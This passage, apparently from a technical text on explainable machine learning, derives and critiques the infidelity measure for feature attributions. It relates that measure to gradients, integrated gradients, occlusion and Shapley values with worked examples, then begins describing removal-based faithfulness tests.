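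Sometimes the user's question determines which perturbation to use. Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one classifier that relied on the image and another that relied on the caption. They asked 16 people to work out from the explanations which half a classifier was using. People were right 88% of the time with the scores that minimised infidelity for removing either half, compared with 47% for the gradient and 53% for integrated gradients. The infidelity-minimising scores had an advantage, because their perturbation already divided the picture into the two halves that people had to choose between. But a user who knows what she wants to find out can get the same advantage by choosing a perturbation that matches her question.

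### Deriving the best attribution

For a given perturbation distribution, one can calculate the attribution with the lowest infidelity directly. Write Δ(I) for the actual fall f(x) − f(x − I). Each perturbation is then one observation in a regression, with I as the explanatory variables, Δ(I) as the value to predict and φ as the coefficients. Minimising infidelity is therefore ordinary least squares without an intercept. Expanding the square gives

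INFD(φ) = φᵀ E[IIᵀ] φ − 2 φᵀ E[I Δ(I)] + E[Δ(I)²],

where IIᵀ is the matrix with IᵢIⱼ in row i and column j. This is a quadratic function of φ that never curves downwards, so it is lowest where its derivative is zero:

E[IIᵀ] φ = E[I Δ(I)].

If E[IIᵀ] has an inverse, there is exactly one solution,

φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I Δ(I)],

which is the form that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, use.

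Proposition 2.1 of Yeh and colleagues rewrites this in terms of integrated gradients. Let IG(f, x, I) be the average gradient along the straight line from x − I to x, before the usual multiplication by the distance travelled. The change in a function along a line equals the step times the average gradient on the way, so Δ(I) = Iᵀ IG(f, x, I). Substituting this into the solution gives

φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[IIᵀ IG(f, x, I)].

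The attribution that minimises infidelity is therefore a weighted average of integrated gradients, each using a different altered input x − I as its baseline. Yeh and colleagues compare it to SmoothGrad with different weights.

The weights here are matrices, which makes this an unusual kind of average. For the three equally likely removals, the average gradients are (3, 1/3) when x₁ goes, (3, 1) when x₂ goes and (8/3, 1/3) when both go. Their plain average is (26/9, 5/9), with an infidelity of 0.136. Multiplying by IIᵀ keeps only the part of each average gradient that affects the output in the direction I, leaving (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3). These add up to (6, 4), and the three matrices add up to one with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The equations to solve are therefore

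2φ₁ + φ₂ = 6 and φ₁ + 2φ₂ = 4,

and the solution is φ* = (8/3, 2/3). None of the four methods in the table gives these scores.

Integrated gradients are not essential to the result. Yeh and colleagues point out that any other vector v with Iᵀv = Iᵀ IG(f, x, I) = Δ(I) would work equally well in the formula. The formula depends on the model only through the outputs f(x) and f(x − I), so one can compute φ* for a model whose gradients are unavailable.

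### When there is more than one best attribution

E[IIᵀ] has no inverse if the perturbations leave some direction untested. If the only perturbation removes both features of the running function, the equations reduce to φ₁ + φ₂ = 3. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy this, but so does the attribution (100, −97), and all three have zero infidelity.

Yeh and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is the pseudo-inverse, which picks the shortest of the tied vectors, here (1.5, 1.5). The other is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to E[IIᵀ], which leads to almost the same scores. A slightly noisy baseline breaks the tie differently. If each baseline value has independent normal noise with standard deviation s, the unique minimiser is

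( (5 + s²)/(2 + s²), (1 + s² + s⁴)/(2 + s²) ),

which approaches (2.5, 0.5) as s goes to zero. These are the Shapley values, but only by coincidence. The limit is the gradient at the baseline, (2, 0), plus an equal share for each feature of the 1 still missing from the total. So two ways of repairing the same calculation give x₂ either half of the credit or a sixth of it, and infidelity for the original perturbation cannot tell them apart.

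Images run into this problem constantly. A black pixel compared with a black baseline never changes, so its row in E[IIᵀ] is all zeros. Yeh and colleagues get round this by solving for contribution scores c instead. They draw a vector z with a 1 for each feature to remove and a 0 for each feature to keep, and minimise E[(z·c − Δ)²]. The solution is

c* = E[zzᵀ]⁻¹ E[z Δ],

in which zzᵀ no longer depends on how bright the pixels are.

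Sampling can also leave the matrix without an inverse. A matrix estimated from m perturbations has rank at most m, so a 784-pixel image needs at least 784 samples for an inverse to exist, and Yeh and colleagues drew 20,000. Even an invertible matrix can be so close to singular that rounding errors dominate the result. Wang and colleagues had this problem with graph data and got stable results only after discarding the matrix components with singular values below 0.0001.

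### The floor that interactions set

Even the best attribution has an infidelity of 1/9 for the three removals. Let e₁, e₂ and e₁₂ be the errors, predicted fall minus actual fall, for removing x₁, x₂ and both. Because a linear score predicts the joint removal by adding up the separate ones,

e₁ + e₂ − e₁₂ = (φ₁ − 3) + (φ₂ − 1) − (φ₁ + φ₂ − 3) = −1

whatever φ is. The 1 is the interaction x₁²x₂, which every removal wipes out. The scores can only move this error around. Its mean square is smallest when all three removals bear an equal part, −1/3, −1/3 and 1/3, and that gives 1/9.

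The lowest achievable infidelity also depends on the probability of each removal. If the three removals have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₁₂, it is 1/(1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₁₂), which is largest when the probabilities are equal. It drops to 0.069 when they are 45%, 45% and 10%, and to zero if the joint removal never happens. A low infidelity can therefore mean that the interaction was rarely tested.

If the perturbations vary in size, curvature raises the minimum infidelity even when features don't interact. Suppose f(x) = x² at x = 1, and the perturbation subtracts either 1 or 0.5 with equal probability. The output falls by 1 or by 0.75, so an exact score would be 1 for the larger perturbation and 1.5 for the smaller. Infidelity is lowest at a score of 1.1, where it equals 0.025.

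Completing the square in the regression formula separates the floor from the attribution's own error:

INFD(φ) = INFD(φ*) + (φ − φ*)ᵀ E[IIᵀ] (φ − φ*).

No choice of scores can reduce the infidelity in the table below 0.111. This minimum makes up about 7% of the gradient's infidelity of 1.667, but two-thirds of the Shapley value's 0.167. A raw infidelity is hard to interpret without this minimum, which takes only one more regression on the same samples to compute.

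Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, find a similar limit for explanations of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. They give each feature its own curve and add the curves together. If the features are independent, the best such sum misses exactly the part of the model's variance that comes from interactions. Curvature adds no error because the curves can fit it, so this limit is less strict than the lower bound on infidelity.

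### Replacing the linear prediction

One way below the floor is to stop predicting with a linear score. Wang and colleagues do this for graph neural networks, models that classify the nodes of a network such as papers linked by citations. They replace I·φ with the change in a simpler function p:

E[ ( [p(x) − p(x − I)] − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ],

where x contains both the features of the nodes and the weights of the links. If p is linear, this is ordinary infidelity.

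The extension is necessary because each layer of such a network multiplies by the matrix of links again, so with several layers the output depends on products of link weights. Wang and colleagues prove that the kind of network they study is locally linear in the node features when the links are fixed, but not in the links when there is more than one graph layer. Their p therefore has a separate term for neighbours at each distance, from one step up to the number of layers. The same least-squares calculation finds the coefficients of p, and its gradients serve as the scores for nodes and links. In their 2022 experiments, this lowered the error by up to three orders of magnitude compared with earlier methods.

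However, a good p does not guarantee good scores. For the running function, p = 2x₁ + x₁x₂ predicts all three removals exactly, so its generalised infidelity is zero. But its gradient at (1,1) is (3, 1), the same as the occlusion scores, which have an ordinary infidelity of 0.333. The scores alone do not include the x₁x₂ term that made p accurate.

### Estimating infidelity

An input with d features has 2ᵈ − 1 possible removals, far too many to try for a photograph, and noise can take infinitely many values. Researchers therefore use Monte Carlo sampling, drawing m perturbations at random and averaging the squared errors. Yeh and colleagues drew 1,000 for each input and averaged the results over 50 inputs. Newer work often uses far fewer. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, uses 50 per image, and Selbæk and Hammer use 50 per data point. The default is 10 in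 both Captum's *Metrics*, the evaluation module of a widely used attribution library, and Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations.

Ten samples are very few for a single input. If the model is smooth and the perturbations are small normal noise, the error of each prediction is also roughly normal, and the infidelity estimated from m samples has a relative standard deviation of about √(2/m). That is 45% with 10 samples, 20% with 50 and 4.5% with 1,000. Averaging over many inputs reduces the noise in the average, but it does not make a claim about one applicant's explanation more reliable. For the running function with the three removals, the Shapley value has lower infidelity than integrated gradients, but ten samples give the wrong order about a third of the time, even when both methods are evaluated on the same samples. With 1,000 samples, this happens about once in 100,000 tries.

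When the noise is small, with standard deviation σ in each feature, the infidelity of scores φ for a smooth model f is about σ²·‖φ − ∇f‖². The test then measures how far the scores are from the gradient, so the gradient itself will almost always score best. Infidelity also grows with σ². Captum's example uses σ = 0.003 and *FRInGe* uses σ = 0.02, which alone makes infidelity about 44 times as large for the same scores. By default, Quantus blacks out square patches four pixels wide, which tests removal rather than small noise. Captum requires the user to supply the perturbation. Papers that report "infidelity" from these tools may therefore have measured quite different things.

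Some researchers therefore qualify their results. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) notes that any perturbation distribution has its own bias, and treats its faithfulness scores as valid under one protocol for images. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the choice of baseline also changes how methods rank in related tests that delete or insert features. Sarpong and Commey want every study to report its perturbation distribution, among other choices.

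Infidelity is defined for per-unit scores. It multiplies φ by the size of the change, so contribution scores fail it even when they are correct. At (2,1), the running function's output falls from 8 to 0 without x₁ and from 8 to 4 without x₂. Occlusion reports these falls as (8, 4). With I = (2, 0), the formula multiplies 8 by 2 and predicts a fall of 16. The infidelity for removing one feature at a time is then 32 instead of 0. Captum has a setting that corrects for this by dividing each change by the feature's distance from the baseline.

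Confusing the two kinds of score can give a wrong explanation lower infidelity than a right one. For the earlier applicant, whose log odds had weights 3, 2 and 1, the correct contributions were 0.3, −2 and 1.5. Tested directly with small noise, they have an infidelity of 23.54σ². Another applicant, one unit above average on every feature, has contributions of 3, 2 and 1. If the first applicant were given these contributions by mistake, the infidelity would be a perfect zero because they equal the weights.

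A similar problem may explain a recent result against infidelity. Selbæk and Hammer tested six measures of explanation quality by deliberately damaging explanations. One kind of damage shuffled a feature's effects among its values, so that a high income might receive the effect of a low one. They report that infidelity, with noise of 0.2 standard deviations, failed this test. Their SHAP and LIME explanations consist of contribution scores. If these went into the formula without being converted to per-unit scores, the failure reflects the set-up more than it reflects infidelity as Yeh and colleagues defined it.

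*Rescaling.* Some methods produce scores whose overall size is arbitrary, so Yeh and colleagues multiplied each attribution by the best possible constant before scoring it:

β = E[(I·φ) Δ(I)] / E[(I·φ)²].

Captum offers this rescaling as an option, and the code of attribench, a benchmarking library, always applies it. It can reverse a ranking. For the three removals, the gradient's β is 2/3, which turns (4, 1) into (8/3, 2/3), the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity. Its infidelity drops from 1.667 to 0.111, below the Shapley value (0.118), occlusion (0.128) and integrated gradients (0.160). The gradient has the right proportions but overstates the amounts, so the rescaled result would mislead a reader who needs the amounts.

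A worse side effect of rescaling is that β can be negative. The scores (−4, −1) receive β = −2/3 and end up with the same infidelity as (4, 1), although they get the direction of every effect wrong. If there is only one perturbation, such as removing everything, β makes the prediction exact for any attribution that predicts a nonzero change. Quantus has an option to take the absolute value of every score, which carries a different risk. At (1, −1.5), where the running function's gradient is (−1, 1), this option raises the infidelity for very small single-feature steps from 0 to 2 per squared step.

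Infidelity is in squared units of the output, so it depends on the output's scale. If a model reports percentages instead of fractions, infidelity rises by a factor of 10,000 with no change in what the model does. In the 2019 experiments with square patches, the gradient scored 2.38 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 15.99 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 0.25 on ImageNet (larger ones). The low ImageNet score does not make the gradient most faithful there, because the best available attributions, the minimisers, scored 0.46, 2.27 and 0.04. The gradient's infidelity was about five to seven times theirs on all three datasets.

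The infidelity of an explanation can depend on whether the model's output is expressed as a probability or as log odds. Suppose a model's log odds are 2x₁ + 2x₂, and we explain its output at (1,1) relative to a baseline of (0,0). Removing either feature lowers the log odds by 2 and removing both lowers them by 4, so the scores (2, 2) have an infidelity of zero. The probability falls by 0.101 when either feature is removed and by 0.482 when both are. No pair of additive scores matches all of these changes, and the lowest achievable infidelity is about a tenth of the mean squared change in the output. For this reason, attribench computes infidelity separately for each transformation of the output.

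Selbæk and Hammer also compared infidelity with their own measure, which adds up each feature's effects to rebuild the model's predictions and checks the match on new data. Its scale does not depend on the output's units. When they ranked four explanation methods for the same model and dataset, the two measures agreed moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.433. The correlation fell to 0.120 when they pooled 13 datasets and four types of model into one ranking, which fits the problem of infidelity's scale.

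## How minimising infidelity relates to completeness, dummy, gradients and Shapley values

The attribution scores that minimise infidelity depend on the perturbation distribution, so choosing a distribution amounts to choosing an attribution method. Yeh and colleagues work out the result of this choice in four cases (Propositions 2.2 to 2.5). All four can be checked on the running function f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁²x₂ at (1,1), with baseline (0,0).

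### Removing everything: completeness

If the only perturbation is I = x − x′, there is nothing to average, and infidelity is a single squared number:

INFD(φ) = ( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)φᵢ − [f(x) − f(x′)] )².

Infidelity on this one test is zero exactly when the contribution scores (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)φᵢ add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is completeness (Proposition 2.2).

The test is weak. For the running function, the scores (100, −97) pass it, but their infidelity is 9,506.5 when we remove one feature at a time, each with equal probability.

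Yeh and colleagues name three methods that satisfy completeness: integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which both pass scores backwards through a network. But Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can violate completeness when a network multiplies the outputs of two units, as some recurrent networks do. Their example is max(0, x₁ − 1)·max(0, x₂). At (2,1), with baseline (0,0), its output is 1. DeepLIFT gives the features contributions of 1 and 1, which sum to 2, while integrated gradients gives 3/4 and 1/4.

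### Changing one feature: from the gradient to occlusion

Now suppose each perturbation picks one feature at random and lowers it by ε. If it picks feature i, the predicted fall is εφᵢ and the actual fall is f(x) − f(x − ε·eᵢ). No other score enters the prediction, so every score can match its own test exactly:

φᵢ = [f(x) − f(x − ε·eᵢ)] / ε.

As ε goes to zero, this becomes the derivative, so the best scores approach the gradient (Proposition 2.3). The probabilities of picking each feature don't matter as long as none is zero.

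Proposition 2.4 also changes one feature at a time, but moves it all the way to a baseline of zero. The predicted change in output, xᵢφᵢ, must then equal f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0), which is the occlusion score.

For the running function, one formula links the gradient and the occlusion scores. Lowering x₁ by ε reduces the output by 4ε − ε², and lowering x₂ by ε reduces it by ε. Dividing each reduction by ε gives the scores that minimise infidelity, (4 − ε, 1). These approach the gradient (4, 1) as ε goes to zero and equal the occlusion scores (3, 1) at ε = 1.

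Ancona and colleagues describe a feature's occlusion score as its value times its average derivative as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value. With x₂ held at 1, the derivative for x₁ is 2 + 2x₁, which averages 3. Integrated gradients differs because it moves x₂ at the same time, which lowers the average to 8/3.

### The Shapley value and its infinite weight

Let z mark the features to remove, as before, and let |z| be their number. Proposition 2.5 gives each removal a weight proportional to

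w(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d,|z|) · |z| · (d − |z|) ],

where C(d,|z|) is the number of sets of that size. These weights are called the Shapley kernel, and the contribution scores that minimise infidelity under them are the Shapley values. The kernel favours very small and very large sets. With ten features, removing a particular feature has a weight of 0.1, while removing a particular set of five has a weight of about 0.0014, a seventieth as much.

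For |z| = 0 and |z| = d, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the kernel is not strictly a probability distribution. The infinite weight on the empty set has no effect, because removing no features leaves the output unchanged and every attribution predicts this correctly. For the full set, any nonzero error would make the total infinite, so the error must be zero and the contribution scores must sum to f(x) − f(x′). Completeness is therefore a constraint on the minimisation, and the finite weights determine which of the attributions that satisfy it is selected.

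With two features, each single removal has a weight of 1/(2·1·1) = 1/2. For the running function, the problem is therefore to minimise

½(φ₁ − 3)² + ½(φ₂ − 1)², subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 3.

Without the constraint, the answer would be the occlusion scores (3, 1), which sum to 4. To bring the sum down to 3 while keeping infidelity as low as possible, we subtract 1/2 from each score, because the two errors have equal weight. This gives (5/2, 1/2), the Shapley values.

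A finite weight on removing both features gives something in between. If it is r times the weight on each single removal, the best scores are

(3 − t, 1 − t), with t = r/(1 + 2r).

At r = 0 these are the occlusion scores. At r = 1, when all three removals count equally, they are (8/3, 2/3), and at r = 10 they sum to about 3.05. They approach the Shapley values only as r goes to infinity, so software that substitutes a large number for the infinite weight will return scores that are almost complete.

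For any number of features, Yeh and colleagues rewrite infidelity as a weighted regression on z and apply a theorem from Lundberg and Lee. Their regression uses the drop in output when features are removed, whereas the Shapley value is usually defined by the rise in output when features are added. Both give the same values because removing features in one order undoes adding them in the reverse order, and the Shapley value averages over all orders.

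The regression is hard to carry out for large inputs. In their 2019 experiments, Yeh and colleagues found that it produced only noise on ImageNet photographs, even after they grouped pixels into two-by-two blocks. They note that later methods estimate Shapley values more efficiently.

### Very small perturbations of any kind

The gradient's advantage under small normal noise extends to other small perturbations that change several features at once. Let I = εU, where U is a bounded random vector and E[UUᵀ] has an inverse, which means that the perturbations leave no direction untested. If f is differentiable at x, then

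f(x) − f(x − εU) = ε·∇f(x)·U + an error that shrinks faster than ε.

The attribution predicts a fall of ε·φ·U. Subtracting the actual fall, squaring, dividing by ε² and averaging gives, in the limit as ε goes to zero,

INFD(φ)/ε² → (φ − ∇f(x))ᵀ E[UUᵀ] (φ − ∇f(x)).

Because E[UUᵀ] has an inverse, the right-hand side is positive unless φ = ∇f(x). (For unbounded noise, such as normal noise, the limit still holds if the slopes of f are bounded.)

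*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* also singles out the gradient, proving that no other attribution is locally quantitatively faithful. An attribution therefore satisfies that definition exactly when its infidelity, divided by ε², tends to zero as the perturbations shrink, provided they test every direction. Neither paper states this equivalence, but it follows from combining their definitions.

The closest published result is in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022). The paper shows that for normal noise of any size, the linear scores with the smallest squared error are the average gradient, which SmoothGrad estimates. These scores approach the gradient as the noise shrinks. The limit above also gives the penalty for every other attribution, and it does not require normal noise.

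The shape of the noise still affects how the other methods rank, even when the perturbations are vanishingly small. Suppose the two components of U have variance 1. If they are uncorrelated, the limits for the running function are 0 for the gradient, 1 for occlusion, 2.22 for integrated gradients and 2.5 for the Shapley value. With a correlation of −0.9, the gradient stays at 0 and occlusion at 1, but integrated gradients drops to 0.62 and the Shapley value to 1.15, so integrated gradients now ranks ahead of occlusion.

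Yeh and colleagues also bound the gradient's infidelity when the perturbations are not vanishingly small. If the curvature of f is at most L near the input, the gradient's infidelity is at most (L²/2)·E[‖I‖⁴]. Halving every perturbation divides this bound by 16. For any other attribution, once the perturbations are small enough, halving them divides the infidelity by only about 4, provided that they cover every direction.

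### Which axioms the best scores satisfy

*Linearity* holds whenever the perturbation distribution is fixed and only one attribution minimises infidelity. That attribution, φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I Δ(I)], depends on the model only through the fall in output Δ(I), and the fall for a·f + b·g is a times the fall for f plus b times the fall for g. For the three equally likely removals, the best scores are (2, 0) for 2x₁ and (2/3, 2/3) for x₁²x₂, which add up to (8/3, 2/3), the best scores for 2x₁ + x₁²x₂. Implementation invariance holds because Δ(I) depends only on the model's outputs.

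Linearity could fail if an auditor chose perturbations by looking for inputs where the model is most sensitive, because two models and their sum may be sensitive in different places. Shanklin and colleagues exclude such procedures from their general form of a faithfulness test by requiring that the rule for selecting comparisons not use the model's outputs.

*Symmetry* holds if swapping the two features leaves the perturbation distribution unchanged, but it can fail otherwise. For the product x₁x₂ at (1,1), suppose that 60% of perturbations remove x₁ alone, 20% remove x₂ alone and 20% remove both. The scores that minimise infidelity are then 6/7 for x₁ and 4/7 for x₂, although swapping the features doesn't change the product.

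*Completeness* can fail even when the perturbations include removing every feature. The scores (8/3, 2/3) sum to 10/3 instead of 3. The extra third comes from the interaction x₁²x₂, which adds 1 to the output but 2/3 to each score. Removing both features is only one of three perturbations here, and matching its effect exactly would increase the error on the other two by more than it reduced the error on that one.

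*Dummy* can fail too, which is more surprising. Add a third feature that the model ignores, set it to 1 with a baseline of 0, and draw all eight subsets of the three features with equal odds. Any subset that includes x₁ lowers the output by 3, any that includes x₂ but not x₁ lowers it by 1, and the rest lower it by 0. Setting the derivatives of infidelity to zero gives

2φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ = 6, φ₁ + 2φ₂ + φ₃ = 4 and φ₁ + φ₂ + 2φ₃ = 3.5.

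The solution is (2.625, 0.625, 0.125), so the ignored feature gets a positive score. If that feature were a loan applicant's sex, the explanation would suggest discrimination even though the model's output does not depend on it.

This happens because the regression has no intercept. An ordinary regression on the same eight removals, with an intercept, gives scores of (2.5, 0.5, 0) and a constant of 0.25. Infidelity has no constant term, because an attribution has to predict no change when the input doesn't change. Least squares compensates by adding 0.125 to every score, including that of the feature the model ignores. With eight ignored features instead of one, each of them would get about 0.045, and all ten scores would sum to 3.45.

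An ignored feature scores zero if the perturbations change one feature at a time, or if its own perturbation averages zero and is independent of the others, as with independent normal noise. Under the Shapley kernel, the completeness constraint makes the ignored feature score zero in the three-feature example, where the scores become (5/2, 1/2, 0). With four or more features, the kernel's finite weights also matter. For example, a model might multiply three features and ignore a fourth, with all features at 1 and a baseline of 0. If we impose completeness but give every removal of fewer than all four features the same weight, the scores that minimise infidelity are 5/16 for each feature in the product and 1/16 for the ignored one.

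The Shapley kernel is the only choice that avoids this for every model, if we impose completeness and let the weight depend only on the number s of features removed. For an ignored feature always to score zero, the weights have to satisfy

w(s + 1)/w(s) = s/(d − s − 1), for every s from 1 to d − 2.

With four features, the ratios are 1/2 and 2, so removing two particular features must have half the weight of removing one or three. The kernel formula gives the same ratios.

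| Perturbations | Best scores for the running function at (1,1) | Sum | Completeness guaranteed | Dummy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything, always | Any two scores that sum to 3 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Vanishing step in one feature | (4, 1), the gradient | 5 | No | Yes |
| Normal noise of standard deviation σ | (4, 1 + σ²), SmoothGrad's average | 5 + σ² | No | Yes |
| Remove one feature | (3, 1), occlusion | 4 | No | Yes |
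| Any removal, equal odds | (8/3, 2/3) | 10/3 | No | No |
| Shapley kernel | (5/2, 1/2), the Shapley value | 3 | Yes | Yes |

The attribution that minimises infidelity can violate the sensitivity axiom if the steps are too small. For 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, any reduction smaller than 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the score that minimises infidelity is zero and the axiom fails. A step all the way to the baseline of 0 lowers the output by 1 and gives a per-unit score of 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise explain that methods such as DeepLIFT use large steps to avoid flat regions.

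These results assume that the perturbations test the features separately. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* gives the example of a credit model that has learned to give everyone from one ethnic group a low score, where most people from that group in the data have low incomes. An approximation that uses only income may predict the model's outputs well and so hide the bias. Similarly, if every perturbation changes income and ethnic group together, attributing the output only to income can give the same infidelity as attributing it only to ethnic group.

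The axioms also leave open whether a set of weights suits a particular use. Shanklin and colleagues examine a US bank's proposed procedure for adverse action notices, in which US lenders must tell people the principal reasons for a decision against them. The procedure ranks possible lists of reasons by their average Shapley contribution. They conclude that the legal setting supports some of the choices behind the procedure, but that its mathematical properties do not justify the rest.

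### When complete scores are locally wrong

The conflict between completeness and local quantitative faithfulness disappears only if

∇f(x)·(x − x′) = f(x) − f(x′),

which happens for the running function only where one of the features is zero. Everywhere else, the two sides differ by 2x₁²x₂.

Like linear models, some deep networks meet the condition. Suppose a network consists of weighted sums without constant terms and units that output max(0, z), and the baseline is zero. Doubling the input then doubles the output, and the output changes at a constant rate along the line from the baseline to the input. Ancona and colleagues show that for such networks, the gradient times the input is identical to both layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. Networks with constant terms have no such guarantee.

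Scores that satisfy completeness can have the wrong sign locally. For example, the classifier 1/(1 + exp(−x²)) outputs 0.562 at x = −0.5 and 0.731 at a baseline of x = 1, so completeness requires a contribution of −0.169. With only one feature, integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value must all return that number. Dividing it by the input's difference from the baseline, −1.5, gives a per-unit score of +0.11, but the gradient at the input is −0.25. A small increase in x therefore lowers the output, although the average slope between the input and the baseline is positive.

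(The contribution is negative, like the gradient, but only because the input lies below the baseline. With a baseline of −1, the contribution is still −0.169, while the per-unit score becomes −0.34.)

### Removing sets of every size

Ancona and colleagues define a property called sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the contribution scores in the set add up to the fall in output when those features are removed together. This means the attribution has zero infidelity when each perturbation removes a random set of n features. Sensitivity-d, where d is the total number of features, is completeness, and only occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1.

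According to Yeh and colleagues, small sets of features test whether scores capture the importance of individual features, while large sets test whether they capture the features' combined importance. For example, when Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, only the larger squares produced an attribution map that focused on the main subject.

Sensitivity-1 sets each feature's score to the drop in output when that feature alone is removed. For larger n, sensitivity-n then requires the drop from removing any n features together to equal the sum of their separate drops. The function in the running example does not meet this requirement. In these terms, Ancona and colleagues' result on predicting every removal is that their methods satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

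A model can behave linearly in this sense without being linear. The function x₁² + x₂² is curved, but at (1,1), with a zero baseline, removing either feature lowers its output by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2. The occlusion scores (1, 1) therefore satisfy sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2, as do integrated gradients and the Shapley value. The gradient times the input gives (2, 2) and satisfies neither. Interaction between features prevents occlusion from satisfying sensitivity at every subset size at once, but curvature alone does not.

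### Attributions as local approximations

Han and colleagues put infidelity's basic idea in a more general form, which they call local function approximation. It has four ingredients: a class G of simple models, a distribution of noise ξ, a rule for combining the noise with the input x, and a loss ℓ that measures how far the simple model g is from f. The explanation is the g in G that minimises

E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ].

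They show that eight attribution methods fit this form, all with linear models. The loss compares either the outputs of the two models or their slopes with respect to the noise. Six of the eight are these, with a zero baseline:

| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus normal noise, as the noise vanishes | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | x plus normal noise | Slopes |
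| Integrated gradients | αx, with α uniform between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Random removals, weighted by closeness to x | Outputs |
| Shapley value, by regression | Random removals, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Removal of one feature | Falls in output |

Fitting a linear model to the slopes of f singles out integrated gradients, whereas Proposition 2.2 does not. At the point αx, the slope of f for feature i is xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ, while a linear model has the same slope everywhere. The constant slope with the smallest squared error is the average of f's slopes over α from 0 to 1, which is the integrated-gradients score.

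DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not fit the framework, because they can violate implementation invariance.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Each model in G has a largest loss over all possible inputs, and D is the smallest of these largest losses. However well an explanation approximates f in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest loss is at least D. This is because we can choose a neighbourhood that contains the input where the explanation does worst. The loss at that input is the explanation's largest loss anywhere, which cannot be smaller than D.

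For the running function, the errors of any attribution on the three removals satisfy e₁ + e₂ − e₁₂ = −1, so at least one error has an absolute value of 1/3 or more. The theorem gives the same bound, because D is 1/9 when the loss is squared error and these removals are the only inputs.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The bad neighbourhood may consist of inputs that no user cares about, and the proof does not show that accuracy in one neighbourhood reduces accuracy in another. A conflict between two particular requirements, such as completeness and local quantitative faithfulness, needs a separate proof. The theorem is also trivial when f belongs to G, because D is then zero.

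Their experiments are more informative about practice. In 2022, they explained neural networks that predicted life expectancy and credit repayment, using 100 test points per dataset. They then altered the features that each method ranked highest or lowest and recorded how much the prediction changed. The methods did well on the kind of change from which they compute their scores. LIME, the Shapley value, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when features were set to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when normally distributed noise was added.

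Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that exactly recovers the model when the model is linear. For continuous features, this favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that uses normally distributed noise. The other methods return each weight times the feature's value. Part of the difference is just that the first group scores a feature's effect per unit, while the others score its contribution. Han and colleagues point out that a small change to the loss would let integrated gradients recover the weights.

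Their argument against removing features in continuous data is stronger. The function sin(πx) is zero at both x = 1 and x = 0, so removing the feature at x = 1 gives an occlusion score of zero, even though the slope there is −π. A method that compares only those two points cannot detect how the function behaves between them, whatever loss it uses.

### Scores for groups of features

Scoring groups of features as well as single ones can also reduce the error. In *Faith-Shap* (2022), Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar score every group of up to ℓ features. The predicted output for a set of present features is the sum of the scores of all the groups inside it. They choose the scores that minimise the weighted squared error over all sets.

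Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar extend linearity, symmetry, dummy and completeness to groups of features. These axioms alone do not determine a unique set of scores, and earlier proposals added further axioms that they find less intuitive. They instead require the scores to minimise a weighted squared error, and prove that only one method that does so satisfies all four axioms. Its weights are given by the Shapley kernel, with infinite weight on the empty and full sets. When the maximum group size ℓ is 1, the scores are the ordinary Shapley values.

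For the running function with ℓ = 2, x₁ gets 2, x₂ gets 0 and the pair gets 1. These scores predict all four on/off combinations exactly, and they keep the interaction separate instead of dividing it between the features.

Group scores can be harder to interpret, however. For the product x₁x₂x₃, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, the Shapley values are 1/3 each. With ℓ = 2, every pair gets 1/2 and every single feature gets −1/6. This reduces the total squared error over the six sets of one or two features from 5/3 to 1/6, but it gives each feature a negative individual score even though adding a feature never lowers the output. The number of scores also grows quickly. A model with 20 features has 210 scores when ℓ = 2, and 190 of them are for pairs.

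## Faithfulness tests that remove or keep features, and why they disagree

Infidelity depends on the size of every score, but users often get only a ranked list of reasons or a few highlighted words. Researchers have therefore devised tests that need only a ranking or a selected set of features. These tests remove some features, or keep only some, and measure how the output changes. Different tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even without measurement error.

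### The main tests

f(x without S) is the output when we set the features in S to their baseline values, and f(only S) is the output when we set all the other features to theirs.

*Faithfulness correlation*, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, is the closest to infidelity. The tester draws random sets S of n features each and computes

FC(φ) = Corr( f(x) − f(x without S), Σ φⱼ over the features j in S ),

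the Pearson correlation between the actual falls in output and the sums of the contribution scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged, since every set has n features. An attribution can therefore get a perfect result while crediting a feature that the model ignores. For the running function 2x₁ + x₁²x₂ at (1,1) with n = 1, there are only two sets, and any attribution that puts x₁ above x₂ has a correlation of 1, including (100, −97).

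*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency* come from DeYoung and colleagues, who designed them in 2020 for models that classify text. Both evaluate a rationale R, a set of words that supposedly led to the prediction. With f as the probability of the predicted class,

COMP(R) = f(x) − f(x without R) and SUFF(R) = f(x) − f(only R).

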